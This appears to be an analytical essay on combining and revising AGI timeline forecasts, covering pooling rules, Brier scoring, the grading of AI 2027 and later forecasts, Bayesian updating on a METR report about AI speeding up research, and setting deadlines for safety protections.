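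The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that averaging log odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose the future is divided into three periods, before 2030, the 2030s, and everything later (including never), and each of three forecasters gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, a fair average should give each period a third. Averaging log odds gives each one 32.5%, leaving about 2.5% unassigned. Applying the rule to running totals, as in the formula above, assigns the missing 2.5%, but all of it goes to the 2030s because they are in the middle. These errors are small, but they show that the result depends on how one divides up the future, whereas a mixture gives each period a third either way.

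### Which rule has forecast best

Averaging log odds has a good record on yes-or-no questions that resolve soon. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested several rules on 69 geopolitical questions, with forecasts from more than 1,300 people. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities, and it did better still with extremizing, which multiplies the averaged log odds by a number above 1 to move the result away from 50%. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reports that medians and log-odds averages also consistently beat averaged probabilities on single questions from Metaculus. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which pooled thirty forecasts per question from forecasting tournaments, the median generally did better than the mean.

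Extremizing works because each person usually knows only part of the evidence. If several people lean the same way for different reasons, their combined reasons justify more confidence than any one person has. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, for a pooling rule very similar to averaged log odds, a small push away from 50% is more likely to help than to harm on any non-trivial problem.

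For AGI, it is unclear whether the average forecast should be moved up or down. Suppose two forecasters each give 25% to AGI by the end of 2028, based on independent evidence. If both would have said 10% without that evidence, each piece of evidence tripled the odds, and together they justify 50%. If both would have said 50%, each piece divided the odds by three, and together they justify only 10%. Extremizing would lower the 25% in both cases, but in the first it should rise. Nobody knows what the right starting probability for AGI was, and as the base rates showed, reasonable people can differ about it by a factor of ten.

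In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each of three rules for combining forecasts is correct. Averaging probabilities is correct when exactly one of several accounts applies and nobody knows which. Multiplying odds is correct when the forecasters have independent evidence and started from the same probability, though the result needs correcting if that probability wasn't 50%. Averaging log odds is correct when the forecasters are repeating the same evidence. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the three rules give 55%, 63% and 57%. All three are above 50%, so checking only whether the combined forecast was on the correct side of 50% would not distinguish the rules.

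Most of these tests used single probabilities. For whole distributions, the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) finds that mixtures are generally too wide, while averaging percentiles (the equivalent of averaging dates) gives a narrower result. But the better rule depends on how far ahead the forecasts look. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) reports that mixtures were too wide for short-term disease forecasts. For longer-term forecasts of COVID-19, the best rule was a mixture that leaves out the most extreme probabilities at each point, because the individual models were more overconfident that far ahead.

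AGI forecasts are for years or decades ahead, and none can be checked against results yet. Howerton and colleagues suggest that in such cases, the choice between a mixture and averaging percentiles should depend on why the forecasters disagree. In their simulated epidemic, some models assumed that immunity fades and others that it lasts. This assumption strongly affected the total number of cases, and for that total the mixture did better on 84% of simulated outcomes. For the height of the peak, the models differed mainly in their estimate of one rate, and averaging percentiles did slightly better, on 54%.

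Disagreement about AGI looks more like the dispute about immunity. People differ over whether growth in time horizons accelerates, whether a shortage of computing power will hold back automated research, and whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. If one side is right about any of these, the truth won't lie halfway between them. A mixture is therefore the better default, though some of the disagreement is surely noise, which will make the mixture somewhat too wide.

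### Pooling the August forecasts for the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of 16 August 2026 are a convenient example because all three authors predicted the date of the same event, the Automated Coder (AC), under the same assumptions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's p10, median and p90 are January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Halstead's are January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050, and Lifland's are June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070.

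To estimate each forecaster's probabilities for other dates, we need a rule for filling in the curve between the stated points. The COVID-19 project described in *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* joined them with straight lines, which works well with the 23 points it had for each forecast. With only three points, straight lines spread the probability after the median far too evenly. For Halstead, they would give a 61% chance of an AC by January 2035, but his own estimate was 80%.

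The table below interpolates between stated points using the logarithm of the wait since August 2026, so each doubling of the wait between two points adds the same amount of probability. This gives Halstead 72% by January 2035, which is still low but closer. The three points don't determine the curve's shape beyond the p90, so Kokotajlo's probability after April 2030 could be anywhere from 90% to 100%. The three authors have equal weights.

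| AC by January of | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland | Mixture | Averaged dates | Averaged log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 55% | 38% | 25% | 39% | 36% | 38% |
| 2029 | 75% | 50% | 40% | 55% | 50% | 56% |
| 2030 | 87% | 56% | 50% | 64% | 57% | 67% |
| 2035 | 90–100% | 72% | 64% | 75–79% | 72% | 78% or more |
| 2050 | 90–100% | 90% | 80% | 87–90% | 90% | 87% or more |

The average of the three medians is December 2028. The mixture and the log-odds average both reach 50% around September 2028. If the curves were filled in with straight lines between the stated points, the mixture's median would also be December 2028, so the three-month gap is no larger than the error from filling in the curves. Anyone who wants only a central date can use any of the three rules here.

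The average of the medians is fragile, though. If Lifland had moved his median from January 2030 to January 2050, the average would have moved to August 2035, more than five years after Kokotajlo's p90. The mixture's median would have moved only to about February 2029. And if Lifland had given "never" more than 50%, he would have had no median to average, but the mixture would still have been defined.

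The rules also give different probabilities that an AC will arrive by a given date. For January 2030, the mixture gives 64% and averaging dates gives 57%, because Lifland's and Halstead's very late dates make the average date later at every percentile above the median. For January 2035, the log-odds average depends heavily on Kokotajlo's probability, which he didn't publish. If his probability is 90%, the log-odds average is 78%, and if his is 99%, it is 88%. If he is certain, the average is 100%, even though Lifland thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that an AC will arrive after that date. Across the same range of values for Kokotajlo, the mixture only moves from 75% to 79%.

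Averaging the three p90s gives May 2050. The mixture's p90 is somewhere between January 2050 and October 2070, and the stated percentiles aren't enough to narrow that range. A group that wants others to pool its forecasts should publish more percentiles, especially high ones.

A pooled probability doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree. The mixture gives 39% for January 2028 when the three individual forecasts range from 25% to 55%, but it would also give 39% if all three forecasters had said 39%. The disagreement matters to someone who could find out more before acting, because learning which forecaster is right would change the forecast a great deal.

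### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord would go further than pooling three colleagues' forecasts. He argues in his Forethought essay that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed experts still disagree. Someone who confines AGI's arrival to a range of only a few years has to believe that hardly anyone who expects it outside that range sees the matter more clearly. But when two equally well-informed people disagree, each sees it more clearly than the other about half the time. Many of the people who disagree also come from other fields, with experience that no single person is well placed to judge.

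Ord adds that the individual forecasts are already broad. Every leading estimate that Epoch AI summarised in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. In the same year, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves had the same shape and overlapped substantially. Ord thinks that one "could do a lot worse" than a mixture of the three.

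Even Kokotajlo, regarded as a leading advocate of short timelines, had a broad distribution in January 2026. When Ord divides it by US presidential term, the most likely term, which is the next one, gets little more than a third of the probability. A government that planned only for that term would have a 28% chance of being caught unprepared before it began and a 37% chance of still waiting when it ended.

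Ord suspects that the two camps disagree partly about emphasis. One warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, meaning that this is likely enough to matter, while the other replies that it will more probably take ten or twenty years. Both claims are true under Ord's own distribution.

Ord's argument is persuasive against a narrow forecast, but it doesn't determine how broad a distribution should be or where most of its probability should lie. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August forecasts for the AC are both broad for their purpose, but their p90s are forty years apart, and they lead to very different plans. The argument also relies on treating the people who disagree as roughly equal, and several of the objections are to that assumption.

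### Forecasters share their evidence

The three August forecasts from the AI Futures Project use the same model and some of the same evidence. Kokotajlo also partly deferred to Lifland, so an equal average counts some of Lifland's opinion twice. The pooled forecast is a fair summary of this group's views, but it represents the wider field poorly.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared evidence reduces the value of extra opinions. If n forecasters have errors of the same size, with variance σ², and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, then

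variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of one half, the average of ten forecasts has a variance of 0.55σ², slightly more than the 0.5σ² that two independent forecasters would give. Adding more forecasters with the same correlation can't bring the variance below 0.5σ².

This is a good reason not to take agreement as proof, but it doesn't undermine Ord's argument, which rests on disagreement. If people with much the same evidence still differ by decades, they must be interpreting it differently, and more of the same evidence may not resolve their disagreement. Shared evidence can also mislead everyone at once, which makes the pooled distribution too narrow. To limit double counting, one can ask forecasters for the view they held before deferring to others, and give three forecasters who use the same model a combined weight closer to that of one forecaster than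 of three.

### Forecasters date different events

A mixture of forecasts for different events doesn't forecast any one of them. The gap between Kokotajlo's forecast and Ord's, for example, reflects both their disagreement about the world and the time between the two events they are forecasting, and averaging the forecasts would mix the two.

This objection doesn't apply to Ord's proposed mixture, because all three of the 2023 forecasts were answers to the same question. When forecasts are for different events, one has to convert them first. Lifland gives a 60% chance that superintelligence follows within three years of the AC, and in the table he gives about a 40% chance that the AC arrives by January 2029. If the wait doesn't depend on when the AC arrives, he should give superintelligence at least a 24% chance by January 2032 (60% of 40%), and somewhat more after including cases in which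 the AC comes later and the wait is shorter. One can then average that figure with other people's forecasts of superintelligence.

Even when nobody has estimated the gap between two milestones, their order sets a minimum probability for the earlier one. A person who puts 30% on superintelligence by 2030 must put at least 30% on AI that can replace a company's programmers by then. The August forecasts assume that nobody slows down on purpose, so they shouldn't be averaged with forecasts that allow for a slowdown.

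### Weaker views dilute better ones

Suppose a fourth forecaster joins the three authors and is certain that an AC will never exist. With equal weights, the pooled chance of an AC by January 2030 falls from 64% to 48%, and the median moves from September 2028 to about the middle of 2030. If this person has thought little about AI, the pooled forecast is now worse. Bold forecasts of an early arrival can also make it worse. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines nine people who put someone's chance of winning a lottery at one in a hundred million and one who puts it at one in ten. The average is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying.

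One remedy is to give better forecasters more weight, but nobody has a record of forecasting AGI correctly, and accuracy on shorter-term questions may not carry over. Howerton and colleagues note that equal weights are hard to beat in many fields. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* tested keeping only the most promising ten or twenty of the thirty forecasts on each question, judged by signs such as the forecaster's past accuracy. Fewer of these selections improved on the median of all thirty than on the mean. Much of the benefit of removing bad forecasts therefore seems to come from limiting the influence of outliers, which the median already does.

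A forecaster with good reasons to trust one view over another can still give it more weight. If a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 and a sceptic gives it 10%, weighting the two views equally produces a forecast of 40%. If the forecaster thinks they are four times as likely as the sceptic to have the right picture, the weighted forecast is 58%. Ord's argument rules out giving serious opponents zero weight, but it doesn't require equal weights for everyone with an opinion or provide a formula for deciding who is serious.

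Averaging can also widen the distribution twice. A careful forecaster has already allowed for being wrong and for other people's views, so mixing that forecast with others counts the disagreement again. Howerton and colleagues cite a proof that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is well calibrated only if the forecasts are identical. This matters less for AGI because individual forecasts are probably too narrow. Halstead thought the model's output was overconfident and lowered it, and the longer-term COVID-19 forecasts were also overconfident. Some extra width is therefore probably an improvement, and leaving out the most extreme probabilities at each date limits it.

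### Strong new evidence should narrow the spread

Ord wrote his essay in the first half of 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029, and he expected it sooner than his co-authors did. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought an SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody slowed down. If forecasters who disagreed in the summer agree by the autumn, keeping the old spread of dates seems unreasonable.

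New evidence should narrow a forecast on average. For the forecaster who found doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months equally likely, evidence four times as probable under the faster rate would move the chances to 80% for the faster rate and 20% for the slower one. The arrival distribution would then have 80% at 20 months and 20% at 40, which is narrower than before but not a single date. Evidence would rule out the slower rate only if it were almost impossible under that rate.

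A piece of evidence can also widen the spread. When a reader asked whether another year of data should make its forecast for automated coding more certain, the AI Futures Project replied that uncertainty should fall on average, but could easily rise if progress turned out slower than expected, since the probability would then spread over more years. In Kokotajlo's split by presidential term, for example, the probability that the event comes after the next two terms rises from 24% to 33% if the current term ends without it and nothing else changes.

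The November evidence justifies a substantial shift towards early dates, but not a narrow distribution. The authors who came to agree were colleagues responding to one report, and its estimate of the speed-up was very uncertain. The report is also much stronger evidence about the present pace than about the obstacles that could stop it later. A forecaster can therefore move a good deal of probability into 2027 and 2028 while keeping a long tail in case one of those obstacles turns out to be real.

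## Checking forecasts against events and revising them

The reasoning behind a forecast for 2033 usually also implies something about next year, which people can check much sooner. Greenblatt did this in August 2025. He had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, the newest model that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. That was 1.8 doublings short, or about eight months behind at that year's pace. He concluded that AI was probably improving somewhat faster than before, but not much faster.

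A near-term prediction is a useful test only if people with different timelines disagree about it. In 2025, someone who expected AGI in 2028 and someone who expected it in 2045 would both have predicted more chatbot users, so growth in users could not show which of them was right. An eight-hour time horizon by August was a better test because it was much more likely if AGI was close. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027 but wished it had also predicted what would happen before then.

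### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is a common way to grade a probability once the answer is known:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If one forecaster gave an event 4%, another gave it 30%, and it happened, the first scores (0.04 − 1)² = 0.92 and the second (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. The second did better, but both did worse than someone who answers 50% to everything, who always scores 0.25. If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.0016 and 0.09.

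Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. A person who believes 30% and says so expects a score of 0.21 (30% of 0.49 plus 70% of 0.09). If the same person says 4% to sound decisive, the expected score worsens to 0.28. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Nguyen and Fithian used several proper rules to choose between methods of estimating time horizons, scoring how well each method predicted results they had held back.

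A single event is weak evidence about who forecasts better. An event with a true chance of 4% still happens once in 25 times on average, and when it does, a forecaster who said 4% scores much worse than one who said 30%. Over 25 such questions with one event among them, the first forecaster has an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.04 and the second has 0.11, where lower is better. People who forecast AI rarely have 25 separate questions to compare. Their errors also tend to occur together, since one unexpectedly good model can beat the forecasts on a dozen benchmarks in the same week.

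### How forecasts from 2025 have done

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of progress with his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders. Many of the forecasts came from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
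| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
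| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Researchers: about 2054. Todd: 7% by the end of 2027 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these problems 28 years before that date. Todd's own forecast of 7% earns a Brier score of 0.86.

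He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A gain from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a low score may be close to a high one.

Grading these forecasts before the year ends favours the conclusion that people expected too little progress. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low at any time, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. Todd thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion by December may turn out too high, but in October he could not yet count it as a miss. The tests also come mostly from mathematics and programming, where AI improves fastest. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large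 effect on GDP or employment by now. Three of his five formal forecasts were within his stated range and two were much too slow, but five forecasts are too few to judge anyone by.

The verdict on company leaders is the least certain part. They often make predictions without giving a probability, so a grader has to decide what each statement meant, and "six to 18 months" allows for a delay of up to a year.

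### Grading *AI 2027*

The authors of *AI 2027* filled their scenario with numbers partly so that people could check it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared each number for 2025 with what had happened and expressed the result as a pace. A pace of 65% means that the world needs 20 months to cover what the scenario covers in 13. Their overall figure was about 65%, but the individual results varied widely:

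- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- A leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the mistaken graph they had published.

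The total depends on the averaging method. The two authors first averaged within categories such as benchmarks and revenue, which gave 58–66%. Treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They explained why they preferred the lower figures, but they were grading their own work and could have chosen either method.

In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August to a range of 70–90%. New data accounts for some of the rise. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also records that they dropped old predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been much slower than predicted. Removing poor results raises the average even if AI has not improved, though it makes sense to retire predictions for dates long past.

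Kokotajlo uses the pace to forecast. If the scenario puts an event in April 2027, 24 months after publication, a pace of 65% moves it to May 2028, 75% to December 2027 and 90% to about June 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, but the scenario's most disputed claim is that AI will greatly speed up its own development during 2027. The predictions for 2025 hardly test that claim, because someone who expected no such speedup could have made most of them.

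The measures also combine financial figures with AI ability. Naam used figures on real work inside the companies to estimate that the 80% time horizon implied by the scenario was 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. The objections to his figures are serious, but they concern the size of the gap, and the grade of 104% for the same milestone on METR's tasks can't fully describe progress toward it. Some descriptive predictions also failed. The chapters on coding automation held up well, but the scenario had China merging its AI companies' projects by mid-2026, and this had apparently not happened by August.

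### A forecast that looked wrong within two months

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by year's end, but she set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance to a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40.

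In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote on 5 March that, with ten months left in the year, it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She raised her guess for the December horizon to more than 100 hours.

Her first forecast was low because, like Todd, she gave too little weight to the faster trend. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 4.3 months for models since 2023. At that rate, it would double three times in the 13 months between Opus 4.5 and the end of 2026, reaching about 40 hours. She gave only a 20% chance to a horizon longer than that. When two trends are both plausible, a median between them is reasonable, but the range should comfortably cover both.

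Faisal may have overcorrected when she revised her forecast. By her account, METR's November measurements put the leading models at about a working week, which is above her first median, roughly at the top of her first range, and less than half of her new guess. METR had changed its tasks by then, so we can't say firmly whether she overcorrected. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which also makes it harder to grade forecasts that depend on such measurements.

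Grading early could also have misled Cotra. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 began at 5.3 hours, barely above the old record, so the 12-hour estimate could have been partly luck. She allowed for this and also relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, four of them reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

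### One group's revisions from December 2025 to November 2026

Forecasts had been moving later during 2025, and Wiblin prepared an explanation of why experts expected a longer wait. He calls it perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published, because opinion reversed while he was finishing it. The AI Futures Project changed direction at about the same time. It explains each change, so its revisions are easier to follow than most. These are its two longest-serving forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder (AC).

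| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, the AI Futures Project mainly cited faster growth in time horizons. Lifland cut his estimate of the doubling time to 4.5 months, close to Kokotajlo's 4. Coding agents had also become much more useful in practice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was earning money at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

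The group gave a little weight to company researchers who expected automated research even sooner. If nobody at the companies thought an AC was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the belief of those who do has to count slightly in its favour.

The August revision was small, and the authors were more confident in it because three methods of estimating when the AC will arrive agreed. They also decided that all their forecasts would now assume no deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, so the new assumption may explain a little of the change since April.

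Lifland again placed his own date later than the model's to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify. He had done the same in April 2025, when his model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he said 2030. In August 2026 he still thought his own date looked better. Three months later, however, the same caution appeared to have made his forecast less accurate.

On 5 November METR published its assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of the authors' model-based distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up that large by November 2026. If the calculation is right, that forecast has a Brier score of more than 0.92.

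It also reversed an August assessment that AI's contribution to software research was well behind *AI 2027*, and instead put the speed-up from AI five months ahead. Either the contribution jumped within three months, or at least one of the two assessments was badly wrong.

They published new forecasts within five days. Because their model had failed a test, they also used several simpler methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

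| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to AI's speed-up of software research | July or December 2027 |
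| Use Tom Davidson's simplified model, assuming better software alone can sustain an acceleration | During 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Also require a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more research, so their dates could be too late. The second method relies on staff who probably overstate their gains, so its date could also be too early.

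The last two rows come from running the old model with the same inputs as before and discarding every run that didn't match METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 40 in every 1,000 runs match. In most of these, AI improves very quickly, which is why the median falls in February. Requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May removes many of the runs with the steepest growth and makes the date later.

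Filtering the runs is correct if the model is sound and the world is one of its unlikely cases. But a result that the model gave less than a 4% chance is also a sign that the model may be wrong. If it is, there is no particular reason to trust what the surviving runs predict for 2027. The authors looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusions.

Every author thought an SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. METR's report influenced them more than any other evidence they considered.

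### The case that forecasters overreacted

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but two weeks later argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were revising their forecasts too quickly.

Part of the objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research, while many people with long timelines doubt the next step, from an SAR to AI that surpasses experts in every field. They think that step needs data from other kinds of work, which takes time to collect. METR found no evidence about this, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds on it. The objection is stronger against the forecast for TED-AI than against the one for the SAR.

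Tadepalli again argues that growth in computing power for experiments explains much of the speed-up. If this computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

The remaining argument is that AI would have to help researchers implausibly much to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra estimated that it might have to make them ten times as fast, since research also requires computing power, and good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff did report a factor of about 12 in October, but in an informal Slack poll answered with emoji reactions.

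Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would be worth as much as having 49 times as many people, because doubling a team's speed takes about four times as many. If its models gave it that speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, this corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

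The comparison isn't quite fair. GPT-5.2 was already a capable model, so the 1.3 covers only what later models have added, and Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 is far too wide for these differences alone to explain. At least one group of staff has misjudged how much AI helps, so forecasters should be slow to rely on either estimate.

### How far one report should move a forecast

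Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast. A forecaster multiplies the odds of one explanation over another by the ratio of the probabilities of the observed event under each. Suppose a forecaster finds a fast and a slow model of AI progress equally likely, and a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 has a 30% chance under the fast model and a 4% chance under the slow one.

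new odds = (50 ÷ 50) × (30 ÷ 4) = 7.5 to 1

The fast model's probability rises from 50% to 88% (7.5 divided by 8.5).

By the same rule, if November had come without such a speed-up, the odds would have moved to 70 to 96, and the fast model's probability would have fallen to 42%. Beforehand, the forecaster gave the speed-up a 17% chance, halfway between 30% and 4%. A 17% chance of rising to 88% and an 83% chance of falling to 42% average out to the original 50%, so the forecaster had no reason to expect the revision to raise or lower the probability on average.

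A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore a warning sign. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Lifland's medians for AGI as 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. These five moves towards earlier dates suggest that he gave new evidence too little weight each time. He then moved his median later twice in 2025 before moving it earlier again. Mowshowitz's complaint that the November updates made up for earlier neglect is about the same kind of error.

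The 88% assumes that the speed-up definitely happened. What forecasters actually saw was a report estimating it, from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They should therefore compare how likely each model made the report. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reaching its conclusion if the speed-up was real, and a 20% chance if the true speed-up was smaller:

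- Under the fast model, the report had a probability of 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 38%.
- Under the slow model, it had a probability of 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.20 = 22%.

The ratio falls from 7.5 to 1.7, and the fast model rises only to 63%. The table varies the chance of a mistaken report.

| Chance of the same report if the speed-up was smaller | Ratio in favour of the fast model | Fast model's new probability |
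|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 | 88% |
| 5% | 3.4 | 77% |
| 20% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 40% | 1.25 | 56% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% |

A small chance of error matters this much because a real speed-up was so unlikely under the slow model. If that model is right and there is a 5% chance of a mistaken report, most reports of a speed-up would be mistaken (4.8 percentage points out of 8).

A chance of 5% to 20% seems fair. METR's staff saw the removed evidence and have contradicted Anthropic before. But they would not be surprised if the total speed-up were only 1.3x, and Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

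Suppose the fast model gives a 60% chance of an SAR during 2027 and the slow one gives 15%. Before the report, the forecaster put the chance at 37.5%. Taking the report at face value raises it to 55%, while allowing a 20% chance of error raises it only to 43%. Disagreement about how far to trust METR is enough to produce the difference between Lifland and colleagues, who think an SAR in 2027 is likely, and Mowshowitz, who puts the chance somewhat under 50%.

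The calculation can also go wrong by leaving out an explanation. Suppose the forecaster adds Tadepalli's account, in which Anthropic sped up largely by giving researchers more computing power, and assumes that this can't continue for long. The new account starts at 20%, the fast and slow models start at 40% each, and the new account predicts the speed-up as well as the fast model does. Even if the forecaster fully trusts the report, the fast model then rises only to 61%, while the new account rises to 31% and the slow model falls to 8%. The evidence still counts heavily against slow progress up to now, but it supports fast progress in 2027 much less clearly.

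Finally, somebody must have given the 30% figure in advance. Anyone can adjust a model after an event until it gives that event a high probability, but the model then deserves no credit for predicting it. Forecasters who revised in November can avoid this problem next time by publishing what their new views imply for the coming months. The paper's own methods already disagree about 2027. Half of the runs that match only the November speed-up have an SAR by February, whereas extrapolating from staff reports puts it in mid-2028. If there is no SAR by March, the runs that had one by February will have been wrong, and the forecast should move later even though most of 2027 remains.

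## Setting dates by which protections must be ready

Governments and companies can use an arrival distribution to set a deadline for a protection, such as a data centre secure enough to keep out foreign spies, or a team of inspectors able to judge whether an AI system is safe to release. The level of AI capability before which the protection must work is its readiness threshold. Its lead time is how long the project takes from its start to a working result. If F(t) is the chance that AI reaches the threshold by date t, and r is the greatest chance of being late that the planner will accept, then

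latest starting date = (date when F(t) reaches r) − lead time

Suppose the threshold is the Automated Coder (AC) and the protection takes 18 months to build. In August 2026 Lifland put his p10 for the AC at June 2027 and his median at January 2030. The two middle rows of the table use the interpolated version of his forecast from the pooling example.

| Accepted chance of being late | Protection must work by | Latest starting date |
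|---|---|---|
| 10% | June 2027 | December 2025 |
| 25% | January 2028 | July 2026 |
| 40% | January 2029 | July 2027 |
| 50% | January 2030 | July 2028 |

A planner who accepts a 10% risk that the AI arrives before the protection is ready would have had to start eight months before Lifland published the forecast. Planning for the median arrival date allows a start as late as July 2028, but raises that risk to 50%.

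A team that has missed the start date can still estimate its risk of finishing too late. An 18-month project that began in mid-August 2026 would finish in February 2028, and interpolating Lifland's forecast gives about a 27% chance that the AC will exist by then. Shortening the project to 12 months would cut the risk to about 15%. If a team started on time in December 2025 but took 27 months instead of 18, its risk of being late would rise from 10% to 28%.

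The November forecasts made the later starting dates much earlier. Lifland and colleagues now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody slows down, and a company with an SAR would presumably have an AC too. That puts the AC's median no later than December 2027, so an 18-month project that aims for the median had to start by June 2026, two years earlier than the August forecast implied. The starting date for a project that accepts a 10% risk of finishing late can't have moved nearly as much. Lifland's p10 was seven months away in November, so even if an AC had arrived immediately, that starting date would have moved only seven months earlier. Revisions to the forecast therefore affect cautious plans less.

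How much risk to accept depends on what happens if the protection is late. A company can delay a product for a month if its misuse filter isn't ready, so it can set the filter's deadline near the median forecast. It can't recover a model that spies have already copied, so it should accept much less risk of being late on security. But a team that starts very early may spend a year defending against a kind of system that nobody ends up building.

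### Why the threshold usually sits below AGI

The arrival of AGI is a poor deadline for protections because much of the danger could come earlier. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, describes a case in which AI carries out all the engineering, experiments and analysis in AI research while people still choose the direction. Research would not be fully automated in that case, but progress could already be far faster than before.

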